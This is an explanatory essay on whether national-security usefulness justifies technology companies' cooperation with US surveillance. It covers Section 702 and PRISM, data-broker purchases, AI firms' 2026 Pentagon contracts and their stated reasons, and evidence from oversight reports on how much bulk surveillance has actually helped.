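# Whether usefulness justifies cooperation with government surveillance: technology companies, intelligence contracts and public trust

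## What does it mean for a company to cooperate with a surveillance programme?

A surveillance programme is an organised government effort to collect or analyse information about people, whether named targets or whole populations. Governments seldom run one alone. Private companies carry phone calls, store email and gather location records, and they write much of the software that analysts use to search this data. A company cooperates with a programme when it provides such data or software, whether it is a telephone company obeying a court order or a software firm designing a database for a spy agency.

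Companies often defend their work on surveillance programmes by saying that it is useful to national security. The freer a company was to refuse, the stronger its justification needs to be, so a firm that sought a contract needs a better reason than one that can point to a court order.

### Four forms of cooperation

A company has the least freedom in compelled disclosure, when a court order or statute requires it to hand over data. In 2013 a secret court order required Verizon, one of the largest US telephone companies, to give the call records of millions of customers to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. Verizon could have contested the order before a judge, but it could not simply refuse to comply.

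In voluntary or paid data sharing, a company gives or sells data to the government without being ordered to. For example, Venntel, a data broker in Virginia (a company that gathers and resells personal records), chose to sell mobile phone locations to US immigration and border agencies.

A company may also sell a general-purpose tool that an agency uses for intelligence. Anthropic, for example, sells its AI model, Claude, to businesses, the public and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude in US national security agencies in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

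Building a custom system takes the most deliberate effort, because the company's engineers design the product for the agency's task. Anthropic has also supplied custom models to national security customers and, according to Amodei, was the first leading AI developer to do so.

The law separates only compelled disclosure from other forms of cooperation, since a company may ordinarily refuse to share data, sell to the government or build custom systems. The company chooses to do more work as cooperation moves from data sharing to custom building, but it does not necessarily know more about the surveillance. An email provider that obeys an order knows exactly which account it is opening, though perhaps not why, while a company that licenses a general AI model for use on a classified network may never learn of any search made with it.

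### The American rules

Most disputes over cooperation depend on US law, because so many of the companies are American. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police who want to read someone's email must usually get a warrant by showing a judge that they have probable cause, meaning a reasonable factual basis for suspecting a crime. In 1990 the Supreme Court declined to extend the amendment's protection to a foreigner's property abroad, and foreign intelligence law relies heavily on that difference between Americans and everyone else.

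Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 to have a special court oversee spying inside the United States. The FISA court's eleven federal judges sit in secret and usually hear only the government's side. Under the original procedure, the government must show probable cause that each target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

Section 702, which Congress added to the act in 2008, drops that step for foreigners abroad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush had begun a programme under which the NSA intercepted international communications from inside the United States without going to the FISA court. The press exposed that programme in December 2005, and Congress later wrote Section 702 to cover the same kind of collection. The fullest public account of surveillance under the section is the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated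 Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency. The intelligence agencies briefed the board's members and staff on the technical details.

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, certify to the FISA court which categories of foreign intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism or on weapons of mass destruction. They do not name the people they will target. The judges review the rules instead:

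- whether the targeting procedures are reasonably designed to pick out only people outside the United States;
- whether the "minimisation" procedures properly limit what the agencies collect, keep and pass on about Americans;
- whether the collection, under those procedures, complies with the Fourth Amendment.

No judge checks the many individual choices that follow. The PCLOB reported a government estimate of 89,138 targets for 2013. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) put the current figure at hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year.

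Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they still collect messages that Americans send to targets. Analysts may later search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant, which is the practice critics most want to change. The PCLOB found no evidence of intentional abuse and judged the core of the programme reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. But it thought some features brought the programme close to being unconstitutional, including these searches and the unknown, possibly large, number of Americans' messages collected.

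The FISA court can force changes, though its judges depend on what the agencies tell them. In May 2011 the government admitted that its "upstream" collection was broader than it had told the court. In upstream collection, the companies that run the main internet cables help the NSA pick out messages in transit. Data often crosses those cables in bundles, and the NSA's devices took the whole bundle when one message in it matched a target. The PCLOB found that the judges had misunderstood this for more than two years because the government had failed to explain it. Judge John Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the material met neither FISA nor the Fourth Amendment, and told the government to fix them or stop. The NSA rewrote the rules and eventually deleted what it had gathered under the old ones.

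Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the surveillance that FISA does not cover, especially collection outside the United States. No court approves collection under the order. It directs the agencies but gives them no power to compel a company, so a company that helps under the order alone does so by choice. The agencies sometimes collect data on a company's customers without its cooperation. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad.

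### How PRISM works

PRISM is the part of Section 702 collection that goes through email and internet providers. It became public on 6 June 2013, when newspapers reported on slides leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. According to the PCLOB, as of mid-2011 PRISM supplied 91 percent of the internet communications that the NSA acquired under Section 702 each year.

Once the FISA court has approved the year's certification, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send a provider a written directive that obliges it to assist. The provider may challenge the directive in the FISA court, and the government may ask the same court to enforce it. Either side can appeal to a special review court and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. When the PCLOB examined this process, its members knew of no appeals over directives under Section 702 and only one, from 2008,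 under the temporary law that preceded it.

The directive alone does not require a provider to hand over any data. The government must also supply a "selector", a specific address or number that a target uses. A word such as "bomb" or a person's name would not qualify, because neither identifies a particular account. In an example invented by the PCLOB, the NSA learns that John Target, a foreigner outside the United States, uses an email account with an American provider to discuss terrorism with his associates. An analyst applies the targeting procedures and approves the email address for collection. The FBI, acting for the NSA, then sends the address to the provider, which must hand over all communications to or from it until the government withdraws the address.

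Before analysts can see the material, government technicians check that the provider sent only what the government asked for. The NSA receives everything, and the CIA and FBI may receive copies of the raw data. Each agency applies its own minimisation rules.

The first news reports described something more sweeping. According to The Next Web's *Google CEO Larry Page issues further PRISM denial* (2013), the programme reportedly let the government "tap directly into the central servers" of US internet companies. Within a day, Google's chief executive and chief legal officer responded in *What the ...?* (Page and Drummond, 2013) that Google had not joined any programme giving any government direct access to its servers, and that its lawyers reviewed every request and often pushed back. They also wrote that they had not heard of PRISM until the day before and had never heard of an order as broad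 as the one Verizon received.

The Director of National Intelligence backed the companies in a fact sheet on 8 June, reproduced in Lawfare's *DNI Statement on "Facts on the Collection of Intelligence"* (2013). He described PRISM as an internal government computer system for handling what providers supply, and wrote that the government did not unilaterally take information from their servers. Gizmodo pointed out that this conflicted with a leaked slide describing collection "directly from the servers" of named companies, which the *Guardian* had published the same day.

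The PCLOB's later account fits the companies' denials better than it fits the first reports, because a company that must supply data on one address at a time has not opened its servers for agents to browse. The slide may have meant only that the data came from the companies and not from cables in transit, the NSA's other method. Still, the denials were narrower than they sounded to a worried customer. If PRISM was the government's name for its own computer system, a company could obey directives for years and truthfully say that it had never heard of PRISM. It could also hand over a great deal of data without giving the government "direct access".

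Google could not have cleared this up. Section 702 directives require a provider to help in a way that protects the secrecy of the collection, so a company could not confirm that it had received one, let alone describe it. When the PCLOB reported a year later, the government still had not declassified the providers' names, so the board invented one for its example. Page and Drummond complained that such secrecy "undermines the freedoms we all cherish". In January 2014 the Justice Department agreed to let companies publish the number of national security demands they receive, but only in broad ranges.

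### Section 702 after April 2026

Section 702, the legal basis for all this, was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The Trump administration wanted to extend it for 18 months with no reforms, but members of both parties objected, and Congress extended it for ten days, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*. On 30 April Congress extended it for six more weeks, with a House vote of 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). Congress let the section lapse when that extension ran out on 12 June.

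Collection continued after the lapse because the FISA court authorises it for a year at a time, and the statute lets each authorisation run its full term even if the section expires first. Companies are therefore still legally required to hand over data, as McDaniel explained on the day of the lapse. Some lawmakers feared that providers would go to court and stop supplying data while the case ran, though advocates on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail in the end.

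*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the current court orders last until 17 March 2027. As of late November 2026, Congress had not renewed the section. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Democratic majorities take over. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to renew it by then, because he expects the next Congress to pass a very different law. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has fought the section for years, opposes any renewal before then without major reforms. Privacy advocates have long wanted a warrant requirement in particular.

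### Buying data, and what AI adds

Whatever Congress decides about Section 702, agencies can also buy data without a directive or a judge's approval. Phone apps, websites and financial firms collect records of where people go, what they read and what they buy, and brokers sell those records to anyone who pays, including governments. The records governments buy are usually called commercially acquired data.

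A government agency can buy data without a warrant if the purchase does not count as a search. In older cases, the Supreme Court held that people give up much of their Fourth Amendment protection over records they hand to a business, such as a bank. It narrowed that rule in 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, and required a warrant when police make a phone company surrender a customer's location history. But *Carpenter* concerned compelled disclosure, and government lawyers have argued that an agency does not compel anyone or conduct a search when it buys the same sort of record on the open market, because any advertiser could have bought it too. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such purchases. Federal privacy statutes restrict what phone and email providers may give the government, but they mostly do not cover a broker who got the data from a weather app. Critics reply that people lose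 just as much privacy when an agency buys their records as when it compels a company to hand them over. That is hard to deny, but it is an argument about what the law should be as much as about what it is.

Amodei notes that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns. A 2022 report prepared for Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, showed that agencies were already gathering commercial data for intelligence purposes.

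AI changes what an agency can do with records it already holds. A broker's file might show that a phone, with no name attached, is at one address at night and another on weekdays. A property register supplies a name for the first address. A different broker's file links the phone to a browsing history, and a list of political donations adds the owner's party. None of these files reveals much alone. An analyst could always have joined them by hand, but the work took hours or days for each person, so an agency would do it only for people it had some reason to suspect. The labour involved acted as a privacy protection that nobody had legislated. An AI system that can read messy text, match records and repeat the job for millions of people removes most of that labour. Amodei describes the product as "a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

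He wrote that during a contract dispute and offered no demonstration. The technical claim is modest, though, and people with little sympathy for him accept it. In *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, the conservative policy analyst John Peluso wrote that Amodei reads at times like "a leftwing utopian" but agreed that AI lets the government analyse purchased data in ways that were impossible before. His example is a national gun registry, which an agency could assemble from purchased data without a law creating one. Peluso thinks existing law would still prevent a Chinese-style surveillance state, but he wants Congress to update the law and the country to renegotiate what data may be sold, without dismantling the data industry.

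Agencies' purchase of data is also why people argue over the term "mass domestic surveillance". The term means monitoring a country's own residents in bulk, without individual suspicion, but its exact legal scope is disputed. An agency that joins millions of lawfully purchased records might be conducting mass domestic surveillance or, on a narrow reading, might only be analysing data it owns.

In January 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a product for anything the law permits. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed a contract with the clause.

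## What reasons do companies give for intelligence work?

Amodei explained Anthropic's refusal on 26 February 2026, and OpenAI gave its reasons for signing in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) two days later. The companies disagreed about a contract clause, but both thought an AI company should work for the military and intelligence agencies. Their reasons were much like those that Microsoft, Amazon and the software company Palantir had given for years. Google made a similar case in April 2026, when it signed its own contract for classified work.

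Companies mostly rely on six arguments, and often on several at once.

### The technology protects people

The simplest argument is that a country needs defending and good technology helps its defenders do that better, so companies that make such technology should supply it.

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said in October 2018 that the United States "does need to be defended" and predicted trouble if technology companies refused to help (Vanian, 2018, *Amazon's Jeff Bezos Talks Government Contracts and Blue Origin Rockets*). Amazon was bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth $10 billion. Google had just withdrawn from the bidding, partly because the contract conflicted with its AI principles. Microsoft also wanted the contract. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in the company's *Technology and the US military* (2018) that the people who defend the country should have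 its best technology.

Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska also argue that Silicon Valley could not have prospered without the United States and owes it a "moral debt", so its engineers must help to defend it. They compare software to a rifle. If a Marine asks for a better one, the country should build it, and can go on debating whether to send the Marine abroad. Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for armed forces and intelligence agencies, published this argument in April 2026 in *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point summary of the pair's book *The Technological Republic* (2025). The summary drew 32 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

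If the premises are true, they justify supplying many services, from secure email to early warning of an attack, but they do not show that any particular surveillance programme protects anyone. Anthropic has been more specific than most companies. In June 2024 it announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking and identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns. These are still only purposes, and do not establish how much a programme achieves.

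The rifle comparison works best for equipment that keeps a soldier alive, and badly for a system that searches the records of a country's own residents. A debt to a country is presumably a debt to its people, and it is hard to see how watching all of them repays it. Karp might answer that residents also need protection from one another, since he and Zamiska want Silicon Valley to help fight violent crime too. That may be true, but the argument is incomplete without some way to decide how much intrusion a given amount of safety is worth, which a duty to help does not provide.

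### Democracies must stay ahead of autocracies

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, gives the fullest version of this argument:

1. Autocracies, above all China, could use powerful AI to repress their own people permanently and to dominate other countries.
2. Only a country with comparably powerful AI could resist them.
3. Companies in democracies should therefore provide AI to their countries' armed forces and intelligence agencies.

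Surveillance is one of the dangers he has in mind. He thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who never said so openly.

This argument would justify more than the first because it adds urgency. If falling behind could mean permanent subjection, a company might reasonably accept work it would otherwise avoid. Spying on a rival's weapons programme or disrupting its cyberattacks would be easy to defend.

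One weakness is that repression at home does not prove aggression abroad. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. To justify arming a rival state, he also needs evidence that China or another autocracy threatens other countries, and he cites the attack on Ukraine and cyberattacks on Taiwan.

The argument also has no obvious limit. Karp and Zamiska write that America's adversaries will not pause to debate the merits of military technology but "will proceed". Someone could say that about any technology, including mass surveillance of one's own population, which China already practises. Amodei sees this problem, and his rule is to use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack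 it. The reason for wanting democracies to win is that they do not treat their citizens as autocracies do, so a company that helps a democracy watch its whole population weakens its own reason for helping.

### How Google dropped its surveillance pledge

Google used the argument about democracies to explain a change in its own rules. In June 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a set of AI principles. They included four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

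- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons;
- tools for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. It also said it would keep working with the military on things such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

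Google removed the list in February 2025. In the company's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, described a global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They said Google's work would now "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and that the company would assess whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh potential risks".

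Those two phrases closely follow the first and last items on Google's old list, but in a softer form. Google removed the specific bans on weapons and surveillance.

Judging each project on its merits may be more honest than keeping a pledge as vague as Google's. Countries spy on one another constantly and have never agreed on norms for surveillance, so Google could probably have done a lot of intelligence work without breaking its pledge. But Hassabis and Manyika did not explain why a ban on surveillance that violates accepted norms would stop democracies from leading. They wanted democracies to lead because of values such as freedom and respect for human rights, and the ban expressed those values. Outsiders also cannot easily hold Google to an assessment it makes in private, as they could have with a published ban, even a vague one.

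### Elected governments should decide

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered questions from the public on X the day after his company's Pentagon deal. He said the hardest part of the deal for him was surveillance outside the United States. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*, he disliked the US military spying on foreigners but accepted that it would do so to some extent, and added, "I don't think this is up to me to decide."

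Sam Altman argues that decisions about defence affect everyone, so the people who make them should answer to voters. Company executives do not, so he concludes that they should leave such decisions to the government. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) quotes him as "terrified" of a world in which AI companies act as if they had more power than the government.

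Amodei agrees with much of this. He wrote in February that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says 'we are patriotic Americans'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also thinks private companies cannot keep settling these questions in the long term, and that Congress must set the limits. Some critics of military AI share the worry. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the news site The Intercept that she objects to companies making wartime decisions she regards as "ultimately state obligations" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

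The argument is a good reason for a company not to approve or veto individual military operations, but it does not show that the company has to take part. A citizen can accept that Congress decides whether to go to war and still decline a job in an arms factory. Amodei made a similar distinction when he wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose a contractor closer to its own views. The government answered that Anthropic had no right to dictate national policy. That answer would be strong if only one company could do the work, because its refusal would then amount to a veto, but the Pentagon had other suppliers in early 2026.

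It also matters which part of the government decides. Smith reassured Microsoft's employees in 2018 that civilian authorities control the military, naming Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. But neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has settled whether agencies may buy Americans' data in bulk. A company that defers to the Pentagon is letting the department that wants to use the product decide. Voters can hardly correct a classified programme they have never heard of.

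Altman does not fully follow his own principle. In the same session he promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". But American courts make the final decision on what violates the Constitution. If Congress permitted such surveillance and the courts upheld it, Altman would be putting his own judgement above an elected government's by refusing. He might well be right to refuse, but it is hard to see how that would differ in principle from what Anthropic did.

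### A company on the inside can shape the work

In 2018, Smith argued that a responsible technology company should keep working with the armed forces. He reasoned that they will adopt new technology anyway, and that the companies that understand it best can influence how the military uses it if they stay involved. Withdrawing, he wrote, would "reduce our opportunity to engage in the public debate". He made much the same argument in an interview, where he also pointed out that Microsoft had sued the federal government several times over surveillance and immigration (Versano and Heath, 2018).

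Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, repeated the argument in a memo to staff on 28 April 2026. Google had signed its classified contract the day before, despite a letter of protest from hundreds of employees. The Financial Times article *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract* quotes Walker as writing that "staying engaged with governments" would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies.

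OpenAI can point to more definite terms in its contract, which it said let it keep full control of its safety stack (the technical controls around a model, such as filters and monitoring) and place its own engineers and safety researchers alongside the government's users. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. On 2 March it announced additional wording on domestic surveillance, which the Pentagon had accepted within days. Outside pressure may have been partly responsible for the new wording, because the first version had set off a customer boycott, and Altman later apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic".

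OpenAI's negotiations with the Pentagon may be an even better example of inside influence. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and received a document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version and later said that it was not. If OpenAI's account is right, the company got a term removed that a more compliant supplier might have accepted. Outsiders can't see what replaced it, because the government blacked out the matching section of the later classified contract.

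A company can influence a contract without influencing what the agency does afterwards. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026) reports that Altman told employees in early March that operational decisions lay entirely with the military. People familiar with Google's contract told the Financial Times that Google has no veto over government decisions either. Microsoft's lawsuits add little to the argument that working with agencies gives companies influence, since a company can sue the government over surveillance without selling it anything.

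The main problem with this argument is that an executive can always use it to justify staying, because however badly things go, leaving would mean losing what influence remains. A company that relies on it ought to be able to name something it has changed and something that would make it quit. OpenAI has at least tried to do both, since it says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but Walker's claim is much vaguer.

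### The use is lawful

OpenAI relied heavily on the law in its February statement. The contract allowed "all lawful purposes", but it also listed laws the Pentagon must follow when handling private information, including the Fourth Amendment and FISA. OpenAI wrote that the law already tightly restricts domestic surveillance by the military, and that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it. Altman said Anthropic had seemed to want specific prohibitions, whereas OpenAI was comfortable citing the applicable laws.

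Companies argue that the law of a democracy sets what its government may do, and that because the contract permits only lawful uses, the company is not helping with anything society has forbidden. This argument is appealing because the law is public and people can change it, while a company's red lines (the uses it refuses to permit) depend on the consciences of a few executives.

Legality may be nearly the whole justification for compelled disclosure, because a company has a duty to obey a valid order. It is a weaker justification for voluntary work, because it removes one objection without giving any reason to do the work. Relying on it also means assuming that the law is adequate and that agencies follow it. Even a court order can rest on a mistake, as when the FISA court's judges misunderstood upstream collection for more than two years.

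Amodei objects that the law has fallen behind the technology. He told CBS News that analysing bought data about Americans in bulk "actually isn't illegal" and that it "was just never useful before the era of AI". In his essay, he adds that the government could probably record every conversation held in a public place without violating the Constitution. This hardly mattered when nobody could listen to so many recordings, but an AI system could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most of the population. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that legal experts support his narrower point about bought data.

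OpenAI's new wording of 2 March rules out the deliberate tracking of Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI presented this as a clarification, but if agencies may lawfully buy and analyse such data, the new term is stricter than the law, and a company satisfied with the law would not have needed it. OpenAI also said that its contract refers to surveillance law as it stands today, so the contract's limits would remain if the law were later loosened. By March, then, both companies were acting as if legality was not enough, although only OpenAI had a contract that the Pentagon would sign.

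### The tool is general and the user is responsible

The maker of a general-purpose product does not intend or control every use of it. Few people would blame the maker of a spreadsheet program for how a spy uses it, for example. If responsibility depends on intention and control, the agency that uses a product for surveillance is responsible for that use, and the maker is not.

Google's principles have allowed for this idea since 2018, when the company said it would consider whether it was offering general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing custom ones. In 2025 it said it would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available technology. Walker went further in his memo, noting that governments can already get open-source AI models and run them on their own systems.

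The argument would excuse a company that sold an agency the same product it sold everyone else and had no particular reason to expect misuse, but it is less clear that this describes the AI companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the Pentagon, with uses that included "warfighting" and military intelligence. Those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools that now run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon. The government blacked out much of the text, so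 it is hard to tell how far any company altered its underlying model, but building prototypes for a military customer still goes beyond selling it a standard product.

Even a truly general tool may be a poor choice for intelligence work. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that there were "huge risks" because nobody has specifically trained or evaluated Google's general-purpose models for such work.

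This argument is also hard to reconcile with some of the others. A company cannot take credit for shaping the work from the inside and then disclaim responsibility because it has no control, since its share of the responsibility grows with its influence. Walker used both arguments in one memo. His point about open-source models raises another problem, because if governments can already get what they need elsewhere, Google's contract adds less to anyone's protection.

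### Foreign intelligence and domestic surveillance

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept usefulness as a reason for foreign intelligence work but not for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic had permitted some foreign intelligence analysis since 2024, and in October 2025 it was planning to permit more, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The plan would have let Claude make recommendations about foreign intelligence and let the Pentagon use it in cyber operations, as long as a human was involved. In February Amodei wrote that Anthropic supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" but that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values". He told CBS News that the company had no objection to 98 or 99 percent of the military's uses. OpenAI's first red line is also mass domestic surveillance, and its contract cites rules that require a defined foreign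 intelligence purpose when agencies handle private information.

Neither company claims that domestic surveillance would be useless, and Amodei worries more that AI would make it too effective. So by their own account, a company should not assist some programmes even if they would be useful to the government.

The distinction has a reasonable political basis. A government can use police, courts and prisons against its own residents, and it can use what it learns about them to stay in power. It usually has much less power over a foreigner abroad. But the foreigner loses just as much privacy, has no vote and may well be a customer of the same company. Altman's discomfort about spying on foreigners suggests that he takes these objections seriously.

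The data also doesn't divide neatly into foreign and domestic. Section 702 collection, for example, includes Americans' messages. If an analyst used Claude to search it for an American's name, Anthropic would have to decide whether the search was lawful foreign intelligence or the beginning of domestic surveillance. Thousands of such searches might amount to mass surveillance even though one does not, and Amodei didn't specify how many would in his statement. OpenAI has put the question off for now. The Pentagon agreed that its own intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

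## How useful has mass surveillance been?

Companies that argue their technology protects people rely on a factual claim about what surveillance achieves. The best public evidence concerns two NSA programmes that Snowden exposed in June 2013. One was Section 702 collection, and the other gathered most Americans' phone records through court orders like the one Verizon received. Officials defended the two together, but their usefulness turned out to differ greatly.

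### The claim of 54 plots

Two weeks after the first leaks, President Barack Obama said in Berlin that the programmes had averted "at least 50 threats". General Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA, told Congress that they had provided critical leads to help prevent more than 50 "potential terrorist events". Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, went furthest, telling the House that they had "stopped and thwarted" attacks 54 times. Bergen, Sterman and colleagues collected these claims in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014), a study for the think tank New America.

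The number came from a list of 54 cases in which the intelligence agencies said one or both programmes had "contributed to a success story". That is a much weaker claim than Rogers's, since a tip that confirms what the FBI already knows can contribute to a success without preventing anything. Only 12 of the cases involved the phone records.

In October 2013 Senator Patrick Leahy asked Alexander how often terrorist activity would have continued without the phone records. Leahy pointed out that Alexander's deputy had counted one such case. Alexander agreed, though he thought his deputy might have said two. The one case was about sending money to a terrorist group and involved no planned attack.

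### What the phone records added

The government based the phone records programme on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Phone companies sent the NSA new records every day, showing which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years. Analysts could search them only by starting from a number that a designated official had reason to link to terrorism. They could then see that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts of that second group.

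In theory, the database could reveal connections that ordinary requests to phone companies would miss. Suppose a suspect phones someone who looks harmless, and that person often phones a known terrorist. Investigators who requested only the suspect's records might never look past the first contact, but with the database they would see the connection at once. The database also went back further, because the law required companies to keep records for only 18 months.

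The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) is the most thorough public test of whether mass surveillance has been useful. The board had access to classified material and studied all 12 cases. For each, it asked what the records had accomplished and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting the records of particular suspects. It sorted the cases by how the records had helped, sometimes counting one case in several categories.

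| Kind of help | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Ranking leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealing that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome" of a counterterrorism investigation. The details the records provided nearly always repeated what the FBI had found by other means.

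The government's best-known example was a plot to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States emailed him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York, where he learned of the investigation and abandoned the plot. The surveillance that helped to stop the attack targeted a single foreign courier. The phone database later produced the number of an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

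The records helped to identify an unknown suspect in only one case, that of Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his phone number and one in Somalia that it was tracking. Moalin and three other men were later convicted of sending about $8,500 to the terrorist group al-Shabaab. The board accepted that conventional methods might have missed the link or taken longer to find it. But the FBI had investigated Moalin before, and his number had already come up in other open investigations. Bergen and colleagues found that the FBI waited two months before it began to wiretap him, although officials often said that the database saved valuable time.

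Two of the board's five members disagreed. Rachel Brand thought a preventive programme should not have to prove itself by stopping an attack, since its main benefit might come in a future emergency. She also believed the records could have helped prevent the September 11 attacks. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego, and the NSA had listened to the calls without knowing where he was. The majority replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for records of any calls to it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a US visa but had not told the FBI.

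Nobody can completely refute Brand's insurance argument, because nobody can prove that a database will never help. But the argument would justify keeping almost any database. The majority also noted that the programme gave no warning of the subway plot or of the failed attacks on a Christmas Day flight and in Times Square.

Elisebeth Collins Cook, the other dissenter, argued that her colleagues undervalued how much ruling out false leads helps investigators. She had a point, since five of the 12 cases involved help of that kind. But even she agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy. Congress ended it in 2015.

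### What terrorism cases can and cannot show

Bergen and colleagues tested the officials' claims using public records. They compiled a list of 225 people who had worked with al-Qaeda or similar groups or been inspired by them. All had been charged with terrorism by the United States since September 2001 or had died before they could be charged. Bergen and colleagues then used court records and news reports to work out what had started each investigation.

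NSA surveillance of any kind started about 7.5 percent of the investigations. The phone records accounted for at most 1.8 percent, Section 702 for 4.4 percent, and surveillance under an unidentified legal authority for 1.3 percent. Tips from families and local communities accounted for 17.8 percent and informants for 16 percent. For 62 people, or 27.6 percent of the cases, the public record did not show how the investigation began.

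The percentages count people rather than plots, so the 1.8 percent, which consists of Moalin and his three co-defendants, represents one investigation. The 62 unexplained cases matter more. If NSA surveillance had secretly started all of them, its share would rise to 35 percent. That is very unlikely, but the result still depends heavily on what the government chose to reveal.

Benjamin Wittes, the editor of Lawfare, thought the study "fatally flawed". Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, made four objections:

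- The NSA mainly watches foreigners abroad, so a list made up largely of Americans is the wrong place to look for its successes.
- Its best work may never lead to an American prosecution, and when it does, prosecutors usually present the FBI's evidence and leave the NSA's role hidden.
- Information can matter long after an investigation has begun. After the Boston Marathon bombing, for example, investigators needed to know whether the bombers had contacts overseas.
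- Some of the cases began before Congress had passed the laws behind the programmes.

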